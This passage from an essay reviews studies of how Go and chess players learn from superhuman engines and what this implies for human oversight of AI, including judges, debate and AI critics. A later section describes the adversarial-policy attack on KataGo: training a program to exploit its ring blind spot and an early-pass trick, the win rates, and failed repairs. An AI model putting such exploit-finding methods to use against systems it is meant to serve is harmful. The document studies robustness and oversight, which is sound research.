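Learning from the same engine has also made professionals play more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They focused on joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries so that neither side comes out ahead. For each game, they recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought.

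For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of play. After engines became available, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37%. The most popular pattern of the new era rose from almost no use to 18.7% of play. The sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

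This is compatible with the rise in novelty because the Novelty Index measures how early in a game the whole-board position differs from those in all earlier games, whereas the joseki study covers play in one corner. Players can abandon traditional openings, adopt the same few new corner patterns as everyone else, and still combine them in ways nobody has tried.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns accounted for 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players, and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi, Kang and colleagues argue that because engines' moves come without explanations, only a very skilled player can understand a new pattern and follow it up correctly. But the figures would look the same if the best players just copied the engines most diligently. The same study also suggests that preparation leaves room for thought, because professionals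 now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where they can't rely on preparation.

Convergence would be a problem for oversight if it also happened among human judges. Irving and colleagues suggested using majority votes to compensate for unreliable judges, but a vote helps most when people make different mistakes, and judges who had all learned from one AI might share its blind spots.

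### More complicated positions

The studies of move quality don't consider how hard the positions were. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much parts of the board depend on one another. They took KataGo's forecast of which player would end up owning each point, placed an extra stone on a random empty point, and recorded how the forecast changed for each group of stones and each disputed area. Repeating this many times showed which parts of the board had forecasts that changed together.

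The researchers turned these links into a matrix and calculated its largest eigenvalue, which they call strategic tension. It is high when a single move can affect many groups at once, and low when the players can treat each fight separately. To compare periods, they added up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It began to climb after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues note that this resembles an earlier finding that openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Recent professional games are closer in tension to engine games than older ones were. The resemblance seems to lie in how players coordinate the whole board, because they haven't just copied the engines' surface habits, such as the distance between successive moves.

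The early start counts against the claim that AI caused the change. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with better Go programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But Choi and colleagues put Crazy Stone's Elo rating below 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best human players. Professionals had little to learn from a program they could beat almost every time. Something else probably started the rise, and it may also have contributed to the increase after 2016.

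Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners create tangled fights they can't control, so higher tension isn't in itself a sign of greater skill. Professionals seem to take on complexity deliberately, but they don't fully master it. In balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the late middle game, while engines' error rates stay low.

These results also complicate the finding that play between moves 51 and 140 hasn't improved. If players now reach harder positions, they may have become more skilled even if they make as many mistakes as before. The published comparisons don't adjust for difficulty in this way, so they may understate what players have learned.

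### Did the engines cause the improvement?

Shin and colleagues' study of games since 1950 has no control group. Every professional lived through the same events, so something besides engines in 2016 and 2017 could have improved their play. For example, the shock of AlphaGo's victory might have made them study harder. The long flat period makes a coincidence less likely, but a comparison with players who had no access to engines would be better evidence.

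South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Shin, Kim and Kim identified professionals who were serving when the engines appeared and had no access to them for at least six months. The soldiers' play didn't improve. After the release of Leela Zero, players with access narrowed their gap to the engine by 0.278 percentage points more than the soldiers did. Before its release, there was no clear difference between the groups.

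Soldiers also get less ordinary practice, since they can play in at most one tournament a month. The researchers therefore checked players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect of service on their move quality. That check is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.18 points either way, more than half the size of the effect it is meant to support. It also can't separate the effect of using an engine from that of talking to colleagues who use one.

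In their draft, Choi and colleagues instead compare countries. AlphaGo played leading players in South Korea and China, and people in Japan were far less interested in the program, judging by their internet searches. Before February 2017, move quality followed a similar course in all three countries. Afterwards, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Japanese professionals could use the engines too, so this comparison should understate the effect.

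A harder objection is that players learn from the same engine that scores their moves, so those who adopted its mistakes would score better without playing better. Scoring moves with Leela Zero instead helps only a little, because it also learned by playing against itself and may share some of those mistakes.

Shin, Kim and Kim check the measure in two ways. The first looks at a 13-year-old professional who secretly used an engine in an online match in 2020 and later confessed. Her average gap to the engine was 1.02 points in that match, against 2.35 in her other games. This shows only that the measure can detect engine-like moves, which nobody doubts. The second check is more useful. Across all the games, the average gap was 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is slight, but it links the engine's evaluations to who won, which doesn't depend on the engine.

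Choi and colleagues' draft also shows that the players who improved most won more. After engines became available, younger players' chance of winning rose by about three percentage points, and better move quality accounted for part of the increase. The two groups' move quality wasn't diverging before 2017, which makes it less likely that young players would have gained on their elders anyway as they matured. Because every game has a winner and a loser, win rates can show who improved more but not whether everyone improved. The best argument that everyone did is that the engines beat all human players, so playing more like an engine should usually be an improvement.

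The remaining weakness is the focus on openings. The first 60 moves are just over a quarter of a professional game, which averages 216 moves in the Korean data. Shin and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found that learning was concentrated there. That is sensible for studying how people learn, but it can't show how much they have improved overall. The studies that looked further into the game found smaller gains or none.

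Access to engines probably made professionals better at openings when playing unaided. The evidence for the rest of the game is much weaker. We also can't tell from the records whether a player would notice an engine's mistake. Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026, reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026), is more relevant to that question.

### Playing the move without knowing why

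Interviews with professionals suggest that their play has improved faster than their understanding. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, begins each day with KataGo, following its suggestions and trying to work out the reasons for them (Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*). According to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, his moves matched an engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% among all players.

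Kim Chae-young, one of the leading female players, told Griffin that she had to abandon much of what she knew because her intuition "turned out to be wrong". She now learns from KataGo more by developing a new gut feeling than by reasoning through each move. Neither she nor Shin Jin-seo understands all of its moves. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can imitate the engines' moves but haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them.

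Intuition of this kind is a real skill that works without the engine. It could also explain why moves improved even where players weren't repeating the engine's choices. But a person who can't say why a move is good will find it hard to tell when the usual pattern no longer applies. An overseer would often need to recognize such exceptions and defend the decision to other people.

Engines have also changed how players see each other. Kim says the top male players once seemed invincible, but analysing their games with AI showed her how often they make mistakes. Griffin reports that engines have helped women more generally, because women used to have little access to the male circles where the best players trained. Kim's new view of her rivals depends partly on the engine's help, but she keeps the resulting confidence when she plays without it.

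Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, told Griffin that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. He is more positive about AI's effect on ability. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he compared the gap in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo to the gap between heaven and earth. He also said that Go had shown that people's abilities rise quickly as they study and understand AI.

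In an interview quoted in Choi and colleagues' draft, Shin Jin-seo says that engines have made discussions after a game "almost meaningless". Players used to replay a finished game together and argue about which move had been the mistake, but now the engine identifies it. Those arguments gave them practice in judging moves without being shown the answer, which is closer to an overseer's job than choosing moves is. Professionals may have become better at playing while getting less practice at judging, but none of these studies measured whether their ability to judge moves unaided has declined.

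## Chess players who trained with computers

Professional Go players are exceptionally talented and depend on their results for a living, so their gains may not carry over to other people. Chess records cover a much wider range of players. They also go back to a time when computers were weaker than the best human players, so researchers can compare how well weak and strong computers teach.

### Chess computers behind the Iron Curtain

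The first chess computer sold to the public, the Chess Challenger, appeared in the West in 1977. Almost no such machines reached the Soviet Union, which didn't make a competitive one and couldn't easily import microchips because of a Western trade embargo. Soviet players didn't get access until about 1989, as the Iron Curtain fell.

In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) treated this delay as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. They studied more than 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union and more than half a million games from 1970 to 2000. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed rather than how good it was, so anything that helped players everywhere, such as better chess books, should cancel out.

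Gaessler and Piezunka estimate in a working paper that access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points, enough to lift the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. The effect on players who trained with a machine was probably larger, because the researchers knew only whether players lived where machines were on sale, not whether they used one. In games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by about six percentage points. The quality of individual moves also seemed to improve, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

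The timing fits the explanation that training with computers improved players' chess. Western and Soviet players' ratings showed no systematic difference in trend before 1977, Western players pulled ahead while only they had computers, and the gap closed after 1989. But the end of the Cold War also made it easier for Soviet players to travel and compete abroad, which could have helped them catch up.

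Early chess computers always opened the same way when playing White, so their owners usually took White themselves. If practice with computers caused the improvement, players should have improved more in games they played as White. They improved by 0.71 centipawns per move as White and 0.38 as Black, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

### Weaker players gained most

The machines in this study were far from superhuman. The first ones played no better than amateurs. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that the best program players could buy didn't reach a world champion's rating until the early 2000s. While only the West had chess computers, the strongest players could judge a position better than the machines could.

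Gaessler and Piezunka compared each player's rating with that of the strongest machine on sale in the same year, and found that players benefited from training with a computer mainly when it was better than they were. When they repeated the analysis with 250 or 500 points added to the machines' ratings, the estimated benefit shrank. This supports the idea that the benefit depended on the machine really being stronger than the player.

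Players with few human opponents nearby also gained more. In countries with many chess events per player (one standard deviation above the average), the benefit was about a quarter smaller. Players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that they replaced some of their practice against people with practice against computers.

Weaker players gained most, so computers seem to have limited how much the gap between strong and weak players grew. From 1980 to 1988, the standard deviation of ratings grew by about 7 points in Western Europe and 15 in the Soviet Union.

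### Less practice with human mistakes

Gaessler and Piezunka also examined what happened when an opponent blundered, which they defined as a move in the worst tenth by centipawn loss. The table shows their estimates of the difference in the chance of winning, in percentage points, relative to a player who had no access to computers and whose opponent didn't blunder.

| | Opponent doesn't blunder | Opponent blunders |
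|---|---|---|
| No access to chess computers | 0 | +32.4 |
| Access to chess computers | +7.7 | +37.3 |

Players with access to chess computers won more often whether or not their opponent blundered, but their advantage was smaller when the opponent did (4.9 points, compared with 7.7). Gaessler and Piezunka explain that computers don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who train with them get less practice at exploiting human lapses.

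Another possible explanation is that a bad enough blunder makes the game easy for anyone to win, so better training matters less. The 2.8-point difference is also only just statistically significant.

If Gaessler and Piezunka are right, an overseer who trains with an AI that seldom makes a certain kind of mistake may likewise be slow to respond when that mistake appears. They suggest that a training program might work better if it occasionally blundered on purpose to keep learners alert. Their data concern mistakes by human opponents, though, and can't show how well players would catch a computer's mistakes.

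### Asking Stockfish about a finished game

Players on the free chess site Lichess can ask Stockfish to analyse a game they have finished. This analysis is closer to AI-assisted oversight than practising against a 1980s chess computer, because players get a superhuman assessment of decisions they have already made.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied how about 52,000 Lichess players used this feature and whether they improved. Lichess records whether someone requested an analysis but not who, so Riedl and Bogert used only games against computer programs, where the human player almost certainly made the request. They followed each player for up to 50 games, about 403,000 games in total, and scored each game with Lichess's accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 100. The average score was about 88.

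Only 29% of players used the free analysis feature in their first 50 games. Players analysed an average of 1.2 games each, or about four among those who used it.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the total number of games a player had analysed made no difference to how accurately they played later. Riedl and Bogert argued that this total hid two opposite effects. Accuracy rose by 0.06 points after each analysed loss and fell by 0.04 points after each analysed win. Both effects are small, as even ten analysed losses would add only 0.6 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between games.

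Players also seemed to ask for help at the wrong times. They requested an analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. The 2024 version concluded that people can learn from AI feedback but tend to seek it when it doesn't help them.

### Self-selection and the later version

Self-selection weakens that conclusion, because the players decided whether and when to use the engine. Suppose a player enters a tournament a month away and starts reading chess books, concentrating harder and asking Stockfish about their losses. Their play may then improve because of the books and the concentration rather than the engine.

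The 2024 estimates partly address this problem by comparing each player with the same player at other times. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as talent or general ambition, but not for month-to-month changes in motivation.

In a later version of the paper, Riedl and Bogert account for these changes with a three-step method called a control function.

1. They predict whether a player will request an analysis from things that should affect requests but have no direct effect on how well the person plays. These include whether the player knows about the feature and how much other players are using it that day.

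2. They compare the prediction with what the player did. If the predicted chance was 20% and the player made a request, the difference is 0.8, which suggests unusual keenness. If the player made no request, it is −0.2.

3. They include this difference when estimating how earlier analyses affect later accuracy. It should absorb the improvement that comes with being unusually keen, so that what remains is the effect of the analysis itself.

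The later version accounts for motivation and finds that AI feedback has no average causal effect on learning. Motivated players used the engine more and improved more, but they would have improved without it. The conclusion changed because the researchers dealt with motivation differently, not because they studied new players. The later version is best read as their current view, so the 2024 contrast between analysing wins and analysing losses is no longer good evidence that either affects learning.

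Once the method accounts for motivation, players no longer appear to avoid asking for help analysing their losses. The apparent reluctance seems to come from periods of low motivation, when they lose more games and study less.

A control function is only as reliable as the predictors in its first step. Other players' activity predicts requests only weakly, so the method relies heavily on whether a player knows about the feature to predict them. Players may learn about the feature just when they become keener, but that would make the analysis look more useful than it is, so it can't easily explain why the benefit disappeared.

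The more important limit is that most people rarely used the engine. Someone who has analysed four games has had few chances to learn from them. The study gives good reason to doubt that occasional, voluntary use makes people better players, but it provides little evidence about what serious study would do.

Self-selection would mislead an AI company in the same way. If the reviewers who used an AI critic most often also improved most, the company couldn't conclude that the critic had taught them anything.

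### Forty-two updates and fewer openings

Lichess players who had analysed more games were also more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently. The effect on any one person was small. The 2024 coefficient implies that doubling the number of analysed games raised the odds of repeating an opening by about 3%, far less than the paper's own description suggests. The effect was stronger among better players, so beginners learning the standard openings don't fully explain it.

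Self-selection could explain this too, since a player preparing seriously might both use the engine and concentrate on a few openings. To find out whether the engine was the cause, Riedl and Bogert used 42 updates to the Lichess site between 2020 and 2023 as natural experiments. The release notes mentioned the analysis feature for 24 of them but not the other 18. Players had little warning of the updates, so a sudden change in their openings was unlikely to reflect a change in motivation.

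For each day, the researchers measured how likely two randomly chosen games were to have different openings. They compared the 15 days before each site update with the 15 days after, using updates unrelated to analysis as a baseline. After the unrelated updates, the variety of openings rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. After updates that involved analysis, variety fell significantly relative to this baseline.

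Riedl and Bogert conclude that feedback from the same engine causes players to converge on the same openings. But many of the 30-day comparison periods must overlap, because the 42 updates came within about 924 days, or one every 22 days on average. An update that mentions analysis may also have changed other things, and its release notes don't show whether people used the engine more afterwards.

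Even so, the result fits the convergence in professional Go, where players also learned from similar engines. Losing variety is harmful only if the variety was useful, and Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that some of the loss may have come from players abandoning bad openings.

Together, the chess results raise the possibility that AI could make judges agree more without making them more accurate. A company might then mistake their growing agreement for improved judgement.

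### Does the gap between players widen?

Riedl and Bogert also conclude that access to the engine widens the gap between strong and weak players, because stronger players use it more often and more productively. In the 2024 version, players in the stronger half gained an estimated 0.037 accuracy points per analysed game, compared with 0.021 for those in the weaker half. But the weakest players gained more than those in the middle.

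This claim is less well supported than the finding about openings. Both estimates are positive, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding of no average effect. If motivation inflated the overall gain, it may also have inflated the difference between the groups. Strong players could still have benefited even if the average effect was zero, but the 2024 figures can't establish that.

Gaessler and Piezunka, by contrast, found that weaker players gained more. This may be because the best players of the 1980s had little to learn from a computer that played worse than they did. Stockfish plays better than any human, so strong and weak players can both learn from it, and differences in how they use it may matter more. Gaessler and Piezunka's players were also all tournament competitors, who probably had more reason to train than the average Lichess user.

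### Why Go professionals might gain when Lichess players don't

The evidence for learning in professional Go is harder to attribute to self-selection. In the comparison with South Korean soldiers, military service rather than keenness determined who had access to engines. But almost every professional has a strong motive to improve, so even if access helped them, it might not help casual players, who lack that motive.

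Depth of study is another likely reason. A professional may spend hours on one position, trying alternatives and using the engine to look for refutations, while a Lichess player who requests an analysis may glance at the worst mistake and start another game. Riedl and Bogert recorded requests for analysis but not how players used the results, so they discuss deep engagement only as a theory.

The effect of engine strength is easier to examine, because engines have become stronger over time. Bilalić and colleagues studied 11.6 million moves played between 1985 and 2021 by each year's top 20 players, top 20 under age 20, and top 20 over 65. The best players' decisions improved gradually from the mid-1990s, as programs became strong enough to help them. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999, but the internet and game databases were spreading at the same time, so engines may explain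 only part of the improvement.

Chess engines based on neural networks, the technology behind AlphaGo, appeared in the late 2010s. Bilalić and colleagues found no clear improvement among the best players as a result. Judged by a chess engine, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, played no better in those years than in the early 2010s, although he called the chess program AlphaZero his "hero" and went 125 games without a loss.

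One explanation is that chess players had already had superhuman engines for more than a decade, and the new engines were only slightly stronger. Go professionals had no earlier superhuman engines, so they had far more to learn and their improvement was easier to see.

The studies also measured different parts of the game, which may explain some of the contrast between Go and chess. The gains in Go were concentrated in the opening, but Bilalić and colleagues excluded the first ten moves of each chess game because top players often know them by heart. The Lichess accuracy score averages over the whole game, so a small improvement in the opening could be hard to detect.

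Gaessler and Piezunka provide good evidence that a machine has to be stronger than its user to help much. The Lichess result shows that superhuman strength alone isn't enough. It can't show whether Stockfish is so much stronger than ordinary players that they can't understand its advice, because everyone on the site used essentially the same engine.

The effects of motivation and depth of study are much harder to separate, since motivated people also tend to study more thoroughly. Riedl and Bogert's method can reduce the influence of motivation on their estimates, but it can't show what would happen if an unmotivated player studied as a professional does. To find out, researchers have to decide who trains and how. They have done this in a randomised experiment in chess clubs and by teaching grandmasters ideas drawn from AlphaZero.

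## Whether people can catch a superhuman engine's mistakes

Match records show that people can learn from an engine, but not whether they can spot its mistakes. Better evidence of this comes from people who have played against engines, searched for their flaws or worked alongside them.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He resigned the first after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*) and won the second by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that this made him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. He won the third by 11.5 points to take the match 2–1.

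The terms favoured Shin. He began each game with two black stones on the board, and KataGo received half a point for playing White instead of the usual 7.5 or so. In an interview with the blogger Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse put this advantage at about 18 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Morse says the organisers also did not turn on a setting that makes the engine play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

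These terms were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). If each game was even, Shin had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three, so the result isn't surprising. But the organisers were guessing at what would be even. Morse says that professionals win only about 10% of their casual games with the same handicap against FineArt, another superhuman engine. At that rate, a player would win at least two of three games only about 3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the casual games are much faster, which probably hurts the human more, but it still suggests that Shin did far better than an ordinary professional would have.

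### Winning with the engine's own sequences

In the second game, Shin chose an opening called the flying knife, a long and complicated corner sequence that uses up a lot of space, which gave KataGo fewer chances to catch up. According to Morse, people still make mistakes in this sequence after years of study, but Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers from KataGo.

KataGo clearly made Shin better at unaided play, but he wasn't catching its mistakes. He was relying on KataGo's judgement of the sequence, so he would probably have memorised any mistakes it contained.

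The third game had no fierce fighting in the middle, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin began 18.5 points ahead and ended 11.5 ahead, so he lost only seven points to the engine over 221 moves. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those points on purpose, choosing slightly worse moves that led to simpler positions. An overseer might similarly accept a less effective plan from an AI because it is easier to check. But Shin could give up points and still win only because he started with a large lead.

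The first game shows how hard it can be to interpret a strange move by a superhuman engine. KataGo's first move was very unusual, and Morse says Shin took it as a sign that the engine was playing to exploit him rather than simply choosing the best moves. Shin therefore played too defensively, fell behind, and then attacked too hard to make up for it. As far as Morse can tell, the setting that would have explained the move was turned off, and he still finds the move puzzling.

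Fear of the engine affects strong players more generally. 羊城晚报 reports that when an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, human opponents assume it has already worked out the answer. They usually avoid the fight. This is sensible when the engine is nearly always right, but a real blunder might go unpunished because nobody dares to test it.

Shin fought in the second game and survived. Morse thought some of KataGo's moves in that fight may have been slightly weak. People following at home found different moves by giving their own copies of KataGo more time, so even this suspicion came partly from engine analysis.

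The match doesn't show how often Shin can catch KataGo's mistakes, because he had to find good moves rather than judge KataGo's, and he could win without identifying a single error. It does show that the best human player can keep most of an 18-point lead against a superhuman engine running under tight limits.

### Calculating and evaluating

A Go player must calculate and evaluate to choose a move. Calculating, which players call reading, means working out what will happen if one side plays here and the other replies there. Evaluating means judging who is better off in the resulting position.

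Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, although most people would expect the computer to have the advantage there. Shin had difficulty comparing the positions at the end of his calculations. He might see two lines leading to completely different positions, one leaving him ahead by about seven points and the other by about eight, and be unable to tell which was which. KataGo's neural network is much better at such comparisons.

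Shin has described the gap in similar terms. At 18, he lost to HanDol, an engine made by a South Korean games company, and told Aju News that there was "a big difference in judgment". After the second game in 2026, he told reporters that at one point he had thought he would lose. Morse says KataGo was behind throughout. If Morse is right, the world's best player badly misjudged a position in his own game, although he calculated well enough to win it.

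Morse's comparison is one teacher's opinion of three games, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Cerioli and colleagues found that human errors rise in the late middle game, but this doesn't clearly support him either, because calculation and evaluation both get harder there.

If Morse is right, people should be better at catching some kinds of engine error than others. When an engine rates a group of stones as safe, a strong player who doubts this can play out the attack and see whether the group dies. But when the engine rates one quiet move half a point above another, there may be no sequence short enough to show whether the rating is right. In debate, the AI debaters are supposed to turn the second kind of disagreement into the first by arguing until only a checkable step remains.

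### Experts who disagree and beginners who don't

Top players sometimes say KataGo is wrong. Morse recalls that Shin, commenting on his own world championship games, would occasionally call the engine's recommended move an error and name a better one. Morse also thinks anyone who really understands the game can find mistakes in KataGo's advice fairly easily.

These are the closest thing in Go to an overseer rejecting an AI's answer, but Morse doesn't count how often Shin did this or how often he was right. Without both numbers, we can't calculate a catch rate or a false rejection rate. A confident expert who overruled the engine ten times and was right twice might impress viewers as much as one who was right every time.

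Researchers could get the ground truth by letting the engine search for much longer. KataGo Books, a site that publishes exhaustive KataGo analysis of small boards, has done something like this on a 7x7 board. In one variation, the engine's quick judgement was wrong, and the slower analysis corrected it. An experiment could show professionals positions like this, mixed with others where the quick judgement was right, and record which of the engine's recommendations they rejected.

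Morse says that weaker players tend to treat the engine as an answer key and have become far too confident that a move is correct if it matches KataGo's choice. When he was learning, before strong engines were public, he would guess which of his moves had been bad and try something else in the next game. He kept testing these guesses because he wasn't sure they were right.

He now does much the same with KataGo. He first forms a theory, for example that a different move would have been worth half a point more. He then tries the move on the engine, and if it loses three points, he works out why. A player who looks at the engine's move first never has a theory to test. Morse's observations come from teaching, not an experiment. Weaker players may simply have more reason to defer, since they are wrong far more often when they disagree.

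### The ring that Go engines misjudged

The best-documented flaw in Go engines concerns groups of stones that form a ring. A player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. In an attack that exploits the flaw, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses the game because it loses so many stones at once.

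In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the flaw by training a program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Ordinary engines learn by playing against themselves, which teaches them to play well in general. This program learned only from games against KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, so it could specialise in whatever made KataGo fail.

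The first program they trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the program was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained a second program, which discovered the ring. Training the second program took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 2,200 days, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

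The second program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer. But the program wasn't good at Go in any ordinary sense, because amateurs could beat it.

For most of a typical game that it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Someone relying on that estimate to decide when to intervene would have acted too late.

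KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before the program found it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned to exploit it by studying the program's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Other players used the same idea against several other engines.

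Shin, the strongest player in the world, needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo in 2026. Pelrine, a weaker player who knew about one specific flaw in the engine, won after giving it a nine-stone advantage. Knowing about the flaw helped far more than being better at Go. The two players faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions, but the gap is too large for those differences to be the main reason.

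### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the engine's training games from ring positions. The original attacking program soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired engine. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of games at the setting where it had previously won 97%.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more than a year of further training, along with two new ones. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness. The table shows the results of new attacks when the repaired engine searched 65,536 positions per move.

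| Repair | Games won by a new attack |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one fresh attacker won 81% of games when the engine searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. But each repaired engine still lost to some version of the ring. The researchers also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

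People and engines seem to have learned different things from the same examples. Tseng and colleagues note that the new rings look only subtly different from the old ones to a human and are no harder to defend against. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the rest, while the engines had to learn each version almost separately. This is encouraging for oversight, because a human judge who understands an error well may keep catching it after the AI's training has hidden its most obvious form.

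The newest network Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Morse said in 2026 that the obvious versions of the ring no longer work against KataGo, and that the flaw played no part in Shin's wins. He believes many other flaws remain.

### Finding a flaw and understanding it

People usually can't find a superhuman AI's flaws themselves, but they can often understand them once a machine has pointed them out.

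Professionals use KataGo to improve their play, so few of them had reason to look for ways to break it. The moves that set up a ring are also so bad against a competent opponent that nobody trying to play well would make them. We therefore can't learn much from years of expert use about what a determined human search would have found. Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, had constructed a position designed to trip up KataGo, and that position inspired the project. KataGo's developer had also built in protection against weaknesses that people knew about in earlier engines. It is safer to conclude that ordinary use, even by experts over several years, doesn't reliably expose an AI's flaws.

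Morse points out that the ring became famous because it was easy to understand. Other flaws may not be. If attacking programs found ten weaknesses and people could understand only one, that one would get the attention, and people would seem better at understanding flaws than they are.

Go also makes a flaw easy to prove, because anyone can see that the ring has been captured and that KataGo has lost. But if an AI critic reports a flaw in a research plan, the judge usually can't carry out the plan to check whether the critic is right.

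Subject to those limits, the ring is good evidence for one kind of help. A machine searched millions of positions and found an idea that a person would never have tried but could learn, check and apply without the machine. Many critique schemes are meant to divide the work in the same way. The attacking program was rewarded for beating KataGo, not for persuading a human that it had, and an AI critic might lack that advantage.

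### When chess players stopped adding to their engines

If people can catch more of an engine's errors than they introduce, then a person working with an engine should beat the same engine alone. Chess players have tried this since 1998, when Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match with both allowed to consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that he thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating.

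In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines did better than even the strongest machines playing alone. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov credited their skill in getting the machines to examine the right positions deeply. Directing the machines this way is more like Morse's questioning of KataGo than like an expert overruling an engine.

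The advantage seems to have lasted for some years. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that teams of people and engines had won 53 games in a freestyle tournament that year, against 42 for engines alone. The lead is narrow, and it doesn't isolate what the people contributed, because teams could also differ in their computers, choice of engines and prepared openings. A person who prepares better openings helps the team, but doesn't necessarily catch any of the engine's mistakes during the game.

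Engines have improved enormously since then. A player who overrules a nearly perfect engine even occasionally will soon do more harm than good. The human contribution to choosing moves has therefore probably shrunk to almost nothing, but no freestyle result shows when this happened.

People still compete with the help of engines mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. These draws don't settle whether players still add anything to their engines. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so once both sides' engines are strong enough to avoid losing, even a player who improved on the engine's choices would rarely win. A better test would match players who can overrule their engines against unattended engines running on the same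 computers, and would start the games from unbalanced positions where a single mistake could decide the result.

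## Experiments on learning with AI and then working without it

Lichess players chose when to consult Stockfish, so Riedl and Bogert had to separate the effect of the engine from the effect of being keen. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets which kind of AI help. Everyone practises, then takes the same test without AI, so the scores measure unaided skill. Keen people should be about equally common in each group, so a difference in average scores that is too large to be chance must come from the help.

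If one group practises with AI and the other without, the experiment shows whether the AI helps or harms. An experiment that gives both groups AI in different forms shows only which form is better, because both could still be better or worse than practising without AI.

### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani compared two forms of AI help in a 12-week trial with chess clubs. In *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, Glessmer (2026) reports that the 216 players had all trained for at least a year and that about half were 18 or younger. They practised at home, with reminders from their coaches, and could earn $10 plus up to $150 in bonuses.

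The players trained against an engine set to their own level. The software, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, alerted players when there was an important move to find but didn't show them the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed it with an explanation. Both groups received these tips. One group also had a button that showed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

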